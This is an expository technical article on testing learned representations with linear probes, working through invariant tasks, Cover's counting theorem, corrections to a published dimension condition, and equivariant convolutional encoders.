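# Linear Probes and Invariant Tasks: What Probe Tests Can Show About a Learned Representation

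## Probes, invariant tasks and equivalence classes

A neural network that classifies photographs or continues a text turns each input into lists of numbers before producing its output. Each list is called a representation, and the part of the network that produces it is called an encoder. Training sets these numbers, and a person can't learn anything about a photograph of a mug by looking at the 512 numbers that represent it. Researchers therefore often use a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the original input, such as the kind of object in a photograph, from the representation. If the probe predicts well on inputs outside its training data, the representation carries information about that property.

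Most probing studies test one property at a time. A more ambitious approach is to test whether a representation supports a whole family of tasks, such as every task whose answer stays the same when a photograph is turned on its side. The tester must then define "every task" exactly and understand the probe's limits.

### Training a probe on a frozen encoder

The tester collects inputs x with labels y, runs each input through the encoder once, and stores the resulting vector z of d numbers. The tester then trains the probe on part of this data and scores it on the rest. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes this as selecting one function from a probe family, which is a set of candidate functions, and scoring it on a separate dataset. The encoder's weights stay fixed throughout. If the probe's errors could change them, the score would describe a new encoder trained for the task.

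A linear probe computes one score per label:

s = Wz + b

Here W has one row of d weights for each label, and the bias b has one number for each label. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. During training, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the optimizer adjusts W and b to raise the probability of the correct labels. With two labels, a single score w·z + b is enough, and its sign determines the predicted label. The points where this score equals zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), which the bias can shift away from the origin.

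Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, ask which encoders let probes solve every invariant task. They formally define a linear probe as a weight matrix with no bias term. A tester can recover the bias by appending a constant 1 to every representation, which adds one dimension.

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached one to each layer of several image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many different locations. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a bad score is less likely to result from poor fitting. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the general practice to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues,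 that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

### Deciding which inputs count as the same

A tester has one photograph of each of ten types of object, such as a mug, a key and a shoe. Each photograph comes in four orientations, upright and turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which makes 40 inputs. The tester decides that orientation should not matter, so the four pictures of the mug count as equivalent.

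This decision is an equivalence relation, written x ~ x′, which means that every input is equivalent to itself; if x is equivalent to x′, then x′ is equivalent to x; and if x is equivalent to x′ and x′ to x″, then x is equivalent to x″. Quarter-turns meet these conditions because turning back undoes a turn and two quarter-turns in a row make another permitted turn. The relation splits the 40 inputs into K = 10 equivalence classes of four, with no overlap. Each member of a class is a view of the same object.

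Testers are likely to break the last condition, transitivity, by accident. For example, "differs by a tilt of at most 10 degrees" is not transitive, because nine 10-degree tilts in a row add up to a quarter-turn. A tester who treats small tilts as equivalent must also treat as equivalent everything that a chain of small tilts can reach. The same problem arises with augmentations, the random crops and colour shifts that engineers apply to training images. One of the training methods in the 2022 paper by Dubois and colleagues handles it by treating two inputs as equivalent whenever a chain of augmentations connects them.

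The tester chooses the relation, since the photographs do not determine it. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper with the same first author, calls the transformations "user-defined", and its examples include one as drastic as replacing an image with its caption. However, the chosen transformation must not change the right answer. A half-turn is acceptable for mugs but not for digits, because it turns a 6 into a 9.

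Suppose a tester ignores this and probes an encoder on the ten digits, each shown upright and upside down, in a typeface where an upside-down 6 is identical to a 9. Of the 20 pictures, two look like a 6 and two look like a 9, and in each pair one picture is labelled 6 and the other 9. Any probe gets at least two of these four wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 18 out of 20, or 90%, however good the encoder is. The tester may well blame the encoder for the missing 10%, although the relation is at fault. If the tester instead follows the relation consistently, it puts 6 and 9 in a single class, so an encoder that cannot tell them apart can still score 100%.

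A relation can also merge too little. If the tester treats all 40 photographs as different, an encoder can pass the test only by supporting distinctions nobody wants, such as telling the sideways key from the upright one. The 2022 paper's advice for training encoders is to pick augmentations that merge as much as possible while preserving the labels, and it seems just as sensible for testing them.

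### Why one function generates every invariant task

An invariant task is a labelling that gives every view in an equivalence class the same label. "Which object is this?" is invariant under quarter-turns, and so is "does it have a handle?". "Which way up is it?" is a perfectly good question about the same photographs, but it is not invariant, so a test built on this relation gives no information about it. (Where labels are noisy, definitions differ a little: the 2021 paper requires the whole distribution of labels to match across a class, the 2022 paper only the most likely label. For fixed labels the two agree.)

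There are 2⁴⁰ ways, about 1.1 trillion, to put one of two labels on each of 40 photographs. An invariant labelling must give all photographs of the same object the same label, so with ten objects there are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, invariant labellings. Two of them give every object the same label, and the other 1,022 form pairs that differ only in which group has which label. That leaves 511 groupings, where a grouping is an invariant task that sorts the ten classes into two groups.

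All of these come from a single function. A maximal invariant M is a function that gives two inputs the same value exactly when they are equivalent:

x ~ x′ if and only if M(x) = M(x′)

For the photographs, M can map each photograph to its object's number, from 1 to 10. "Has a handle" is invariant but not maximal, since it gives the mug and the teapot the same value. Dubois and colleagues give further examples in their 2021 paper. If the inputs are vectors and rotation does not matter, the length of the vector is a maximal invariant. If the inputs are sequences of coin flips and order does not matter, the number of heads is a maximal invariant. Recording 20 flips takes 20 bits, but the number of heads has only 21 possible values and fits in 5 bits. A maximal invariant is not unique, because renumbering the classes gives another, but any two carry the same information.

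Let f be any invariant labelling. We claim that f(x) = c(M(x)) for some function c, so the label depends on the input only through M.

For each value m that M can have, we define c(m) = f(x), where x is any input with M(x) = m. The choice of x does not matter, because if M(x′) is also m, then x and x′ are equivalent by the definition of M, and f gives equivalent inputs the same label. Conversely, any function of M is constant on each equivalence class, so it is an invariant labelling.

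Statisticians use the same fact in problems with symmetry, as *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) describes. In those problems, each class is a set of points that the symmetries map to one another. In the running example, c is a table with ten rows, one per object, and "every invariant task" means every way of filling in that table.

If a tester can recover M from the representation, they can look up every invariant label in the table. The 2021 paper proves a version of this by showing that predicting M is the hardest invariant task, in the sense that the unavoidable loss on it bounds the extra loss on all the others. But the proof allows any predictor, and a linear probe can't identify the object and then look up its label. A representation may therefore pass a linear test for identifying the ten objects and still fail one for another invariant label.

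### Naming ten objects and sorting them into two groups

Suppose an encoder ignores orientation and represents each of the ten objects by two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Neighboring points are 36 degrees apart.

A linear probe can identify all ten objects if each object's row of W is that object's own point and all biases are zero. An object's score is then the cosine of the angle between its point and the point being classified. This is 1 for the correct object and at most 0.81 for any other, so the correct object always scores highest and naming accuracy is 100%.

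A linear probe cannot separate the objects at odd positions around the circle from those at even positions. With two labels, its boundary is a straight line, which crosses the circle at most twice, so each of the two groups must be an unbroken run of neighbours. The probe can therefore classify at most 6 of the 10 objects correctly on the alternating pattern, where guessing gets 5 on average. Most other groupings are also impossible for it. Choosing two of the ten gaps between objects determines a split into two runs, and there are 45 ways to do this, so a linear probe can solve 45 of the 511 groupings and must fail on the other 466.

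Dubois and colleagues make the same point in the 2022 paper with four classes: cats, dogs, oranges and lemons. They draw a representation from which a linear probe classifies all four correctly but fails on at least one division of them into two groups.

If a linear probe exists for every grouping, then a linear probe also exists that names every object. For each of the ten objects, one of the grouping probes scores that object above zero and the other nine below zero. Stacking these ten probes gives a single probe that names every object, since only the correct score is positive. The same construction works for any number of labels. The groupings are therefore the harder part of the test, and a representation can score well on naming while failing on a great many of them.

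A fair objection to testing every grouping is that most have no practical use. For example, no application requires telling mugs, shoes, chairs, teapots and bicycles from keys, lamps, bananas, hammers and scissors. The 2022 paper lists this among its limitations: only some invariant tasks are meaningful, and a different representation would be best for those. The argument for testing them all is that people often choose an encoder before they know what they will use it for, and nobody has a good definition of "meaningful" for narrowing the set. But the standard is strict, and an encoder that fails on an odd grouping may still do everything its users want.

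### Shattering and population-optimality

In learning theory, a probe family shatters a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, some probe in the family reproduces those labels. Linear probes with a bias shatter the three corners of a triangle, because a line can separate any one corner from the other two. They do not shatter the ten points on the circle.

The full definition of shattering is too strict for an invariance test, since it includes labellings that separate the upright mug from the sideways mug. The 2022 paper therefore uses a weaker version that counts only the invariant labellings, here 1,024 instead of 2⁴⁰. When the encoder maps all four views of an object to one point, as on the circle, this is ordinary shattering of ten points.

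An encoder is population-optimal if, for every invariant task, some probe in the chosen family solves the task perfectly. "Population" refers to all possible inputs, as opposed to a finite sample. The probe may differ from task to task. The definition requires only that it exist, not that a tester could find it from a few dozen labelled examples.

The term "population-optimal" also has a definite meaning only for a specified equivalence relation and probe family. The circle encoder is population-optimal for unrestricted probes but falls well short for linear ones. An encoder that passes with linear probes is one that outputs ten numbers, with a 1 in the position assigned to the object and 0 everywhere else. To solve any grouping, the probe gives weight +1 to the objects in one group and −1 to those in the other. With ten classes, a linear probe with a bias needs at least nine dimensions,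 so this encoder has one more than the minimum.

### Three questions that one accuracy figure can blur

The circle encoder keeps the objects perfectly distinct, but the best linear probe scores 60% on the alternating groups. A tester who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the encoder had lost track of which object was which. Belinkov notes that the probing literature has often used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" for what a score measures without defining them precisely. People tend to confuse three different questions.

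**Is the information present?** In the running example, the information is present if no two different objects share a representation. More generally, mutual information measures how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that probing should estimate this quantity, and that researchers should therefore use the best probe they can find.

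The presence of information about a label is weak evidence that a representation is useful. An encoder cannot add information about the label to what its input already contains, so raw pixels always contain at least as much of it as anything computed from them. The same paper shows that, under a mild assumption, the word representations of a language model contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph.

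Encoders differ in whether a given family of probes can extract the information they preserve. When Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, a 2015-era image classifier, to predict the 1,000 categories it had learned, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers. Later layers cannot contain more information about the category than the input does, so the error fell because that information became easier for a linear probe to extract.

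The answer also depends on how the tester defines the labels. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one labelling into the other, but the translation flips the label on every other move, which a weighted sum cannot do. Lee and colleagues conclude that anyone claiming a property is linearly readable has to specify the model, the place in the model, the property and the data.

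A probe is a separate classifier, so its success doesn't show whether the network's later layers use the same information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to a parallel in human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it. In a clearer case from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had chosen a wrong one from about 50 candidates.

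## How many dimensions a linear probe needs

When ten objects sit on a circle, a linear probe fails on 466 of the 511 groupings because the objects are represented in only two dimensions. More dimensions help, and K − 1 is the fewest that let a linear probe with a bias solve every grouping of K classes, so ten objects need nine dimensions. This result comes from a theorem by Dubois and colleagues, although the theorem's published wording needs two corrections.

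### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem is about encoders that Dubois and colleagues call sample-optimal. Such an encoder is population-optimal, and in addition, probes trained on a limited number of labelled examples do as well as possible in the worst case, whatever that number is. An encoder is sample-optimal for linear probes if and only if it meets three conditions:

- some linear probe can name the equivalence class of every input;
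- the encoder is invariant, so it gives all views in a class the same representation;
- the representations span at least K − 1 dimensions.

The list includes invariance because labelled data is limited. An encoder can be population-optimal even if it represents the upright mug and the sideways mug differently. It still needs just as many dimensions as an invariant encoder, because a tester could pick one view of each of the ten objects, and linear probes would have to realise every labelling of those ten points. An invariant encoder is the simplest case to analyse because it maps K classes to exactly K points.

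### Why K points need K − 1 dimensions

K points are affinely independent if none of them lies on the flat surface through the others. Three points are independent unless they lie on one line, and four are unless they lie in one plane. Each point after the first adds one dimension because it lies outside the flat surface through the earlier points. So K affinely independent points have affine dimension K − 1 and fit only in a space with at least that many dimensions.

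A linear probe with a bias shatters K points exactly when they are affinely independent. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, proves this in a slightly different form, which takes any one of the points as the origin and requires the positions of the rest to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. To check this for the ten objects, the tester subtracts the mug's representation from the other nine, stacks the results into a matrix with nine rows, and computes its rank, which must be 9.

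To see that affine independence is enough, append a constant 1 to each representation. The K points become K rows of d + 1 numbers, and these rows are linearly independent. The equations

w·zᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, K

then have a solution for any targets yᵢ. The tester sets yᵢ to +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the solution is a probe for that grouping.

Now suppose the points are not affinely independent. Then there are coefficients c₁, …, c_K, not all zero, with

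Σ cᵢzᵢ = 0 and Σ cᵢ = 0.

It follows that Σ cᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) = 0 for every w and b. We can put the points with positive coefficients in one group and those with negative coefficients in the other, with any zero-coefficient points in either. A probe that separated the groups would give the first group positive scores and the second negative scores, which would make the sum positive. Since the sum is always zero, no such probe exists. Geometrically, some weighted average of the first group is the same point as some weighted average of the second, and a flat boundary that separated the groups would need to have that point on both sides.

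By the same argument, when a representation is one dimension short, a linear probe can fail on as few as one grouping or as many as half of them. If the ten objects have affine dimension 8, there is only one set of coefficients, up to scaling, and a labelling fails only if it matches the signs of all the nonzero coefficients or reverses them all. With m nonzero coefficients, 2 × 2¹⁰⁻ᵐ of the 1,024 labellings fail. When all ten are nonzero, two labellings fail, and both give the same grouping. The number of failures rises to 256 if the dependency is three objects on a line, and to 512 if it is the key and the shoe sharing a representation.

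Burges's theorem also implies that linear probes with a bias have a VC dimension of d + 1 in d dimensions. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a probe family can shatter in at least one arrangement.

### Correcting "span" and the missing bias

The dimension condition in the theorem uses the span, which is the smallest flat surface that contains the points and also passes through the origin. That isn't quite the right quantity. Take four classes with the representations

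(1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 1).

These four points are the corners of a square at height 1. They span three dimensions, which is K − 1. A linear probe can classify all four correctly if each row of W is the point for that class, because the correct class then scores 3 and the others at most 1. If the encoder is also invariant, it meets all three conditions as published.

A linear probe still fails on the XOR problem, which groups the first two classes, diagonally opposite each other, against the other two. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates have the same sign. The first two points add up to (0, 0, 2), and so do the last two. Any linear probe therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so it can't score one pair positive and the other negative.

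All four points lie in the plane at height 1, so their affine dimension is only 2. The proof starts from Burges's condition, which concerns the points' positions relative to one of them, but wrongly restates it as a condition on their span. The condition should require an affine dimension of K − 1. This would make the naming condition redundant, because affinely independent points allow every labelling.

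The other correction is needed because the paper's formal definition of a linear probe leaves out the bias. If two classes are represented by the numbers 1 and 2, a probe with a bias can separate them by placing its boundary at 1.5. Without a bias, the score is w times the number, which has the same sign for both classes, so K − 1 = 1 dimension is not enough. In general, probes without a bias can realise every labelling only if the K representations are linearly independent, which takes K dimensions. The condition is consistent if it requires either an affine dimension of K − 1 for probes with a bias or a span of dimension K for probes without one. The published version mixes the two by requiring a span of dimension K − 1.

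In one important case, a probe without a bias does almost as well as one with a bias. Dubois and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, training an encoder together with a classifier that names the classes spreads the K points as far apart as possible around the origin. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The K points then add up to zero, and this is their only linear dependency. All its coefficients have the same sign, so a probe without a bias fails only on the two labellings that give every class the same label. In nine dimensions, it can solve all 511 ways of splitting ten objects into two groups. The paper's advice on training therefore still holds after the correction, but a tester who probes someone else's encoder can't assume this arrangement and should fit a bias.

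### Naming takes two dimensions, however many classes there are

Only the groupings require K − 1 dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to name any number of classes, because the classes can be placed around a circle. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, a linear probe still names every class correctly, although the correct class scores 1 and its neighbours 0.99998. But it can only solve groupings that split the circle into two unbroken runs. For ten objects, the 45 solvable groupings give 90 labellings, and the two constant ones bring the total to 92 out of 1,024. For 1,000 objects, the probe can solve 499,500 groupings out of about 5 × 10³⁰⁰.

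Picking out any pair of classes takes only a little more room. Give each class its own angle t and represent it by four numbers: cos t, sin t, cos 2t and sin 2t. To pick out the classes at angles a and b, use the score

−(1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)).

This product expands to a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant, so a linear probe can compute it. It is zero at a and b and negative at every other angle, so a small increase in the bias makes it positive for only those two classes. Extending the list up to cos kt and sin kt lets a probe pick out any k classes using 2k dimensions. So if the smaller group never has more than k classes, 2k dimensions are enough however many classes there are in total. Only groupings with many classes on both sides can require the full K − 1 dimensions.

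The catch is that these constructions separate the classes by tiny amounts. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study the same geometry in search engines that represent each document and each query by a vector and return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. A query corresponds to a probe's weights, and the k documents it returns correspond to one group. Suppose all vectors have length 1, and for every set of k documents out of n there must be a query that scores them above all the others by at least 2γ. Then

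d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof shows that queries for different sets must be at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many such queries. With a required gap of 0.2, returning any 2 of a million documents takes at least 12 dimensions, and returning any 1,000 of them takes at least 3,296.

Training may need far more dimensions than the minimum. Weller and colleagues also dropped the encoder and used gradient descent to adjust the document and query vectors directly, which should be the easiest possible case. They needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents. The construction with angles shows that four are enough, but gradient descent didn't find such a solution, probably because the gaps in it are so small.

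Linear probes also need fewer dimensions if they only have to read a fixed list of properties. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider images described by several concepts, such as the object and its colour, and require linear probes to read every concept correctly in every combination. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Supporting every grouping of these combinations would take 1,023 dimensions, but reading the ten concepts takes only ten, one for each. Fewer than ten would not be enough, because ten flat boundaries can cut a space into 1,024 regions only if the space has at least ten dimensions.

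Uselis and colleagues find part of this structure in the widely used image encoder families CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Each representation is approximately a sum of parts, one per concept, and the parts for different concepts are nearly perpendicular. An encoder can therefore have far too few dimensions for every grouping and still have plenty for the properties that people have names for.

### Counting the groupings that fit in fewer dimensions

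Between two and nine dimensions, a linear probe can solve some groupings of the ten objects but not others. The number of solvable groupings is known exactly if the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian meet this condition with probability 1.

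Let L(K, d) be the number of labellings of K such points that a linear probe with a bias can realise in d dimensions. Add one more point, and consider any realisable labelling of the old ones. If a boundary that produces this labelling can pass through the new point, then nudging it one way or the other puts the new point in either group, and the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Forcing the boundary through a fixed point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways is L(K, d − 1). Hence

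L(K + 1, d) = L(K, d) + L(K, d − 1).

This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle. A single point has two labellings, and starting from there the rule gives

L(K, d) = 2 × [C(K − 1, 0) + C(K − 1, 1) + … + C(K − 1, d)].

Dividing by 2ᴷ gives the share of all labellings that are separable:

share = 2¹⁻ᴷ × Σ C(K − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d.

Orhan (2014), *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives this derivation for probes without a bias, where the sum stops at d − 1. The theorem takes its name from a 1965 paper by the information theorist Thomas Cover, but the count already appears in Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report that traces the proof back to the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

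For ten objects the formula gives:

| Dimensions d | Separable labellings (of 1,024) | Share | Groupings that fail (of 511) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 2% | 502 |
| 2 | 92 | 9% | 466 |
| 3 | 260 | 25% | 382 |
| 4 | 512 | 50% | 256 |
| 5 | 764 | 75% | 130 |
| 6 | 932 | 91% | 46 |
| 7 | 1,004 | 98% | 10 |
| 8 | 1,022 | 99.8% | 1 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 100% | 0 |

The row for two dimensions applies to the circle and also to ten points scattered at random in the plane. The arrangement affects which labellings are separable, but not how many. Four points, for example, have 14 separable labellings out of 16 whether they form a square or a triangle with one point inside. In the square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. In the triangle, a line can separate any two points from the other two, but no line separates the inner point from the three corners, so a linear probe can't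 single it out.

Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021) note in *Capacity of Group-Invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* that special alignments only lower the count. The table therefore gives the maximum for any encoder at each width. No training method could produce a four-dimensional encoder that supports more than half of the labellings of ten objects, though training can influence which labellings the encoder supports.

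### Why "every task" costs so much more than "almost every task"

The share in the formula equals the probability of getting at most d heads when tossing K − 1 fair coins. Cover describes the same link to coin tossing in terms of waiting times. For ten objects there are nine coins, and the probability of at most four heads is exactly one half.

With 1,000 classes, the share of labellings that are separable equals the probability that 999 fair coin flips give at most d heads. The average number of heads is 499.5, with a standard deviation of about 16. Exactly half of the labellings are separable at d = 499. By a normal approximation, the share is about 0.1% at d = 450, 79% at d = 512 and 99% at d = 536. At d = 575, fewer than one labelling in a million is not separable. The share reaches 100% only at d = 999, because all 999 flips can come up heads.

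A probe can therefore solve almost every task once the width exceeds the typical number of heads, about K/2, by a few standard deviations, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of K. Solving every task requires a width of K − 1, the largest possible number of heads. With ten classes, the two requirements are close (seven or eight dimensions against nine), but with 1,000 classes they are more than 400 dimensions apart. As K grows, the share of tasks the probe can solve rises from almost none to almost all over a range of widths that is narrower relative to K. In the limit, this rise becomes a sudden step at two classes per dimension.

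This makes it hard to show by sampling that a linear probe can solve every task. Suppose an encoder places 1,000 classes in general position in 575 dimensions, and a tester tries 1,000 random groupings of them. The chance that a linear probe must fail on at least one is below 0.1%, although more than 10²⁹⁴ impossible groupings exist. Even with ten objects in eight dimensions, where exactly one of the 511 groupings fails, a random sample of 50 misses it about 90% of the time. The tester can rule out such failures without training any probes by computing the rank of the class representations, as in Burges's condition.

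"Almost every" also refers to labellings chosen by coin flips, and real tasks aren't labelled that way. People group mugs with teapots because they have something in common, and an encoder may well place them near each other for the same reason. A linear probe can easily fit a grouping that matches the encoder's arrangement, even when the representation has too few dimensions for it to fit nearly all random groupings.

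Dubois and colleagues call K − 1 dimensions impractical for real encoders because the number of equivalence classes is probably very large, but they still take the theorem as a reason to widen the representation. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, going from 512 to 2,048 dimensions raised the linear-probe accuracy of one of their methods from 45.8% to 47.6%.

Cover's count can't explain that gain. If each of the 100,000 training photographs forms its own equivalence class, then even at 2,048 dimensions fewer than one in 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ random labellings is separable. The extra width helped with recognising 200 meaningful categories, and asking whether every grouping, or almost every grouping, is separable is not a good guide to that task.

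## When transformed inputs get different representations

An invariant encoder gives all four photographs of the mug the same representation, so K classes become K points. Most encoders are not exactly invariant and give the upright and sideways mugs somewhat different representations, so each class becomes a cloud of points. A linear probe then has to put each whole cloud on one side of its boundary, which may take more than K − 1 dimensions.

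### When a flat boundary can separate two groups of clouds

The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. To check a grouping, the tester puts all views of the objects in the first group in one set and all views of the other objects in another. A linear probe with a bias can separate the groups exactly when the convex hulls of the two sets do not meet.

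If the hulls share a point, no probe can separate the groups because, as with K points, the shared point would need both a positive and a negative score. If the hulls do not meet, some shortest segment joins them, and the flat surface that bisects this segment at a right angle separates them. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) uses the same fact to replace each cloud with its convex hull.

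An encoder can keep two objects distinct and still fail this condition. Suppose the mug's four views lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the key's four views all lie at (0.5, 0). The mug and the key never share a representation, but the key lies inside the mug's hull, so no line separates them. It is also not enough for the objects' hulls to be pairwise disjoint. If three objects have small clusters of representations that lie in a row, the middle cluster is inside the hull of the outer two combined.

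A tester can check one grouping without training a probe by using a linear program to find w and b such that yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every stored representation zᵢ, where yᵢ is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. A solution exists exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups do not meet. Checking every grouping of ten objects takes only 511 such programs, but a thousand objects have too many groupings to check one by one, so the tester needs a result that covers all of them at once.

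### Encoders that transform linearly under a group

Farrell and colleagues prove such a result for encoders whose output changes with the view in a regular way. A group is a set of transformations that includes the one that changes nothing, an inverse for every member, and the transformation that results from applying any two members in a row. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. The orbit of an input is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can produce from it, so the mug's four photographs are one orbit, and the ten equivalence classes of the running example are ten orbits.

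An encoder is equivariant if each transformation g of the input multiplies the representation by a matrix that is the same for every input:

z(gx) = π(g) z(x)

Here π(g) is a d × d matrix, and the matrix for two transformations in a row is the product of their matrices. For example, rotating any photograph by 90 degrees might change two coordinates of its representation from (u, v) to (−v, u). Invariance is the special case in which every π(g) is the identity matrix.

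### Separating the orbits by separating their averages

Let A be the average of the matrices π(g) over the group. Then Az is the average of an object's representations over all its views. Farrell and colleagues show that a linear probe can separate a grouping of the orbits exactly when a linear probe can separate the same grouping of these averages.

Suppose a probe separates the orbits. If the mug is in the positive group, all four of its views have positive scores. The score of their average is the average of those four scores, so it is positive too. The same probe therefore separates the averages.

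Now suppose a probe with weights w and bias b separates the averages. Replace w with Aᵀw and keep b. The new score of any view is

(Aᵀw)·π(g)z + b = w·Aπ(g)z + b = w·Az + b.

The last step holds because Aπ(g) = A. Multiplying by π(g) turns each matrix π(h) in the average into π(hg). As h runs through the group, hg does too, so the multiplication only reorders the terms. The new probe therefore gives every view of an object the score that the old probe gave the object's average, and it separates the orbits.

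The averages usually lie in a smaller space than the representations. The same reordering shows that π(g)A = A, so no transformation in the group changes an average. All the averages therefore lie in the fixed subspace, the set of vectors that every π(g) leaves unchanged. The dimension of this subspace, d₀, equals the trace of A (the sum of A's diagonal entries).

The problem is now separating K points in d₀ dimensions. If the averages are in general position, Cover's formula, with d₀ in place of d, gives the share of separable labellings. (Farrell and colleagues state this for probes without a bias.) An equivariant encoder needs d₀ ≥ K − 1 to support every grouping, however large d is.

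### Twelve coordinates of which only four count

Suppose an encoder represents the ten objects by 12 numbers. Eight of them form four pairs, and each pair changes from (u, v) to (−v, u) when the photograph turns by 90 degrees. The other four numbers stay the same. Over the four orientations, a pair takes the values

(u, v), (−v, u), (−u, −v), (v, −u),

which add up to (0, 0). Each object's average therefore has zeros in the eight rotating coordinates, and d₀ = 4.

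A linear probe must fail on at least 256 of the 511 groupings, as it would for any ten points in four dimensions, even though the encoder has 12 dimensions and ten classes require only nine. If all 12 coordinates rotated in pairs, all ten averages would be at the origin, and no linear probe could separate any two objects in all their orientations.

A tester who uses only the ten upright photographs can easily miss this. They give ten points in 12 dimensions, which will normally be affinely independent, so a linear probe can realise every labelling of them. The probe fails only when the tester adds the other orientations. With one view per class, the rank check based on Burges's theorem can pass even when the encoder fails, so the check has to use the class averages.

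The rotating coordinates may still contain plenty of information about the object. The length of each pair, √(u² + v²), is the same in every orientation and may well differ between the mug and the key. But a linear probe cannot use this information because it cannot square its inputs.

An encoder that tracks orientation often has a fixed subspace much smaller than its width. Suppose the mug's four views have linearly independent representations. A quarter-turn moves each representation to the next, so it cyclically shifts the four coordinates of the space they span. Mathematicians call this the regular representation. It fixes only one of the four dimensions, the one along the sum of the four views' representations. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) extends this argument to encoders that are only approximately equivariant.

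The number of fixed dimensions also depends on the size of the group. If the tester cares only about half-turns, four coordinates that shift in this way have two fixed dimensions instead of one, because a half-turn swaps the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Any probe that solves a task for a group also solves it for a smaller group inside it, so a tester who requires less invariance will find at least as many separable groupings.

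### Convolutional layers have one usable dimension per filter

A convolutional layer applies each of its filters, which are small patterns of weights, at every position of an image. Each filter produces a map with one number per position. When the image shifts by three pixels, every map shifts by three positions. The shift in the maps is exact if the image wraps around at the edges, so that pixels that leave on the right come back on the left.

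A shift only rearranges the numbers in a filter's map, so their average is the only linear quantity it cannot change. Each filter therefore gives a linear probe one usable dimension for tasks that ignore shifts. A layer with 64 filters and 32 × 32 positions outputs 65,536 numbers, but the probe has only 64 usable dimensions. It can realise half of all labellings of 130 objects, while the layer's full width would suggest it could do so for about 131,000.

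The layer must also apply a nonlinear function after the filters, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without one, the average of each map would be a weighted sum of the image's average red, green and blue. All 64 averages would then depend only on those three numbers, and adding filters would not help.

Farrell and colleagues tested the formula on two networks. One was a convolutional layer with random weights, given 40 inputs of random noise. The other was VGG-11, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), given 20 photographs. They varied the number of filters, drew 100 random groupings for each point on the curve, and counted how many a logistic regression without a bias could separate. In both networks, the share of separable groupings followed the formula. A set of 100 groupings measures a share near one half only to within about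 ten percentage points, so the match along the whole curve is stronger evidence than the match at any one point.

To make the theorem apply exactly, they changed VGG-11's convolutions so that images wrapped around. With the usual border of zeros instead, the share was somewhat higher than the formula gives, though it still depended on the number of filters in the same way. They also built a layer in which each filter contributes two fixed dimensions. The layer averages each map over entries spaced at one interval and again over entries spaced at another, then applies ReLU to both results. As the theorem predicts, this doubled the number of objects the probe could handle.

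### Average pooling loses nothing, but max pooling can

Convolutional networks usually shrink their maps by pooling, which replaces each small block of positions with one number. Average pooling uses the block's mean, which leaves the average of the whole map unchanged, so it does not affect which invariant groupings a linear probe can solve. This is true even of global average pooling, which reduces each map to a single number. Global average pooling also makes training easier, because every view of an object gives the same representation and the tester needs only one view of each.

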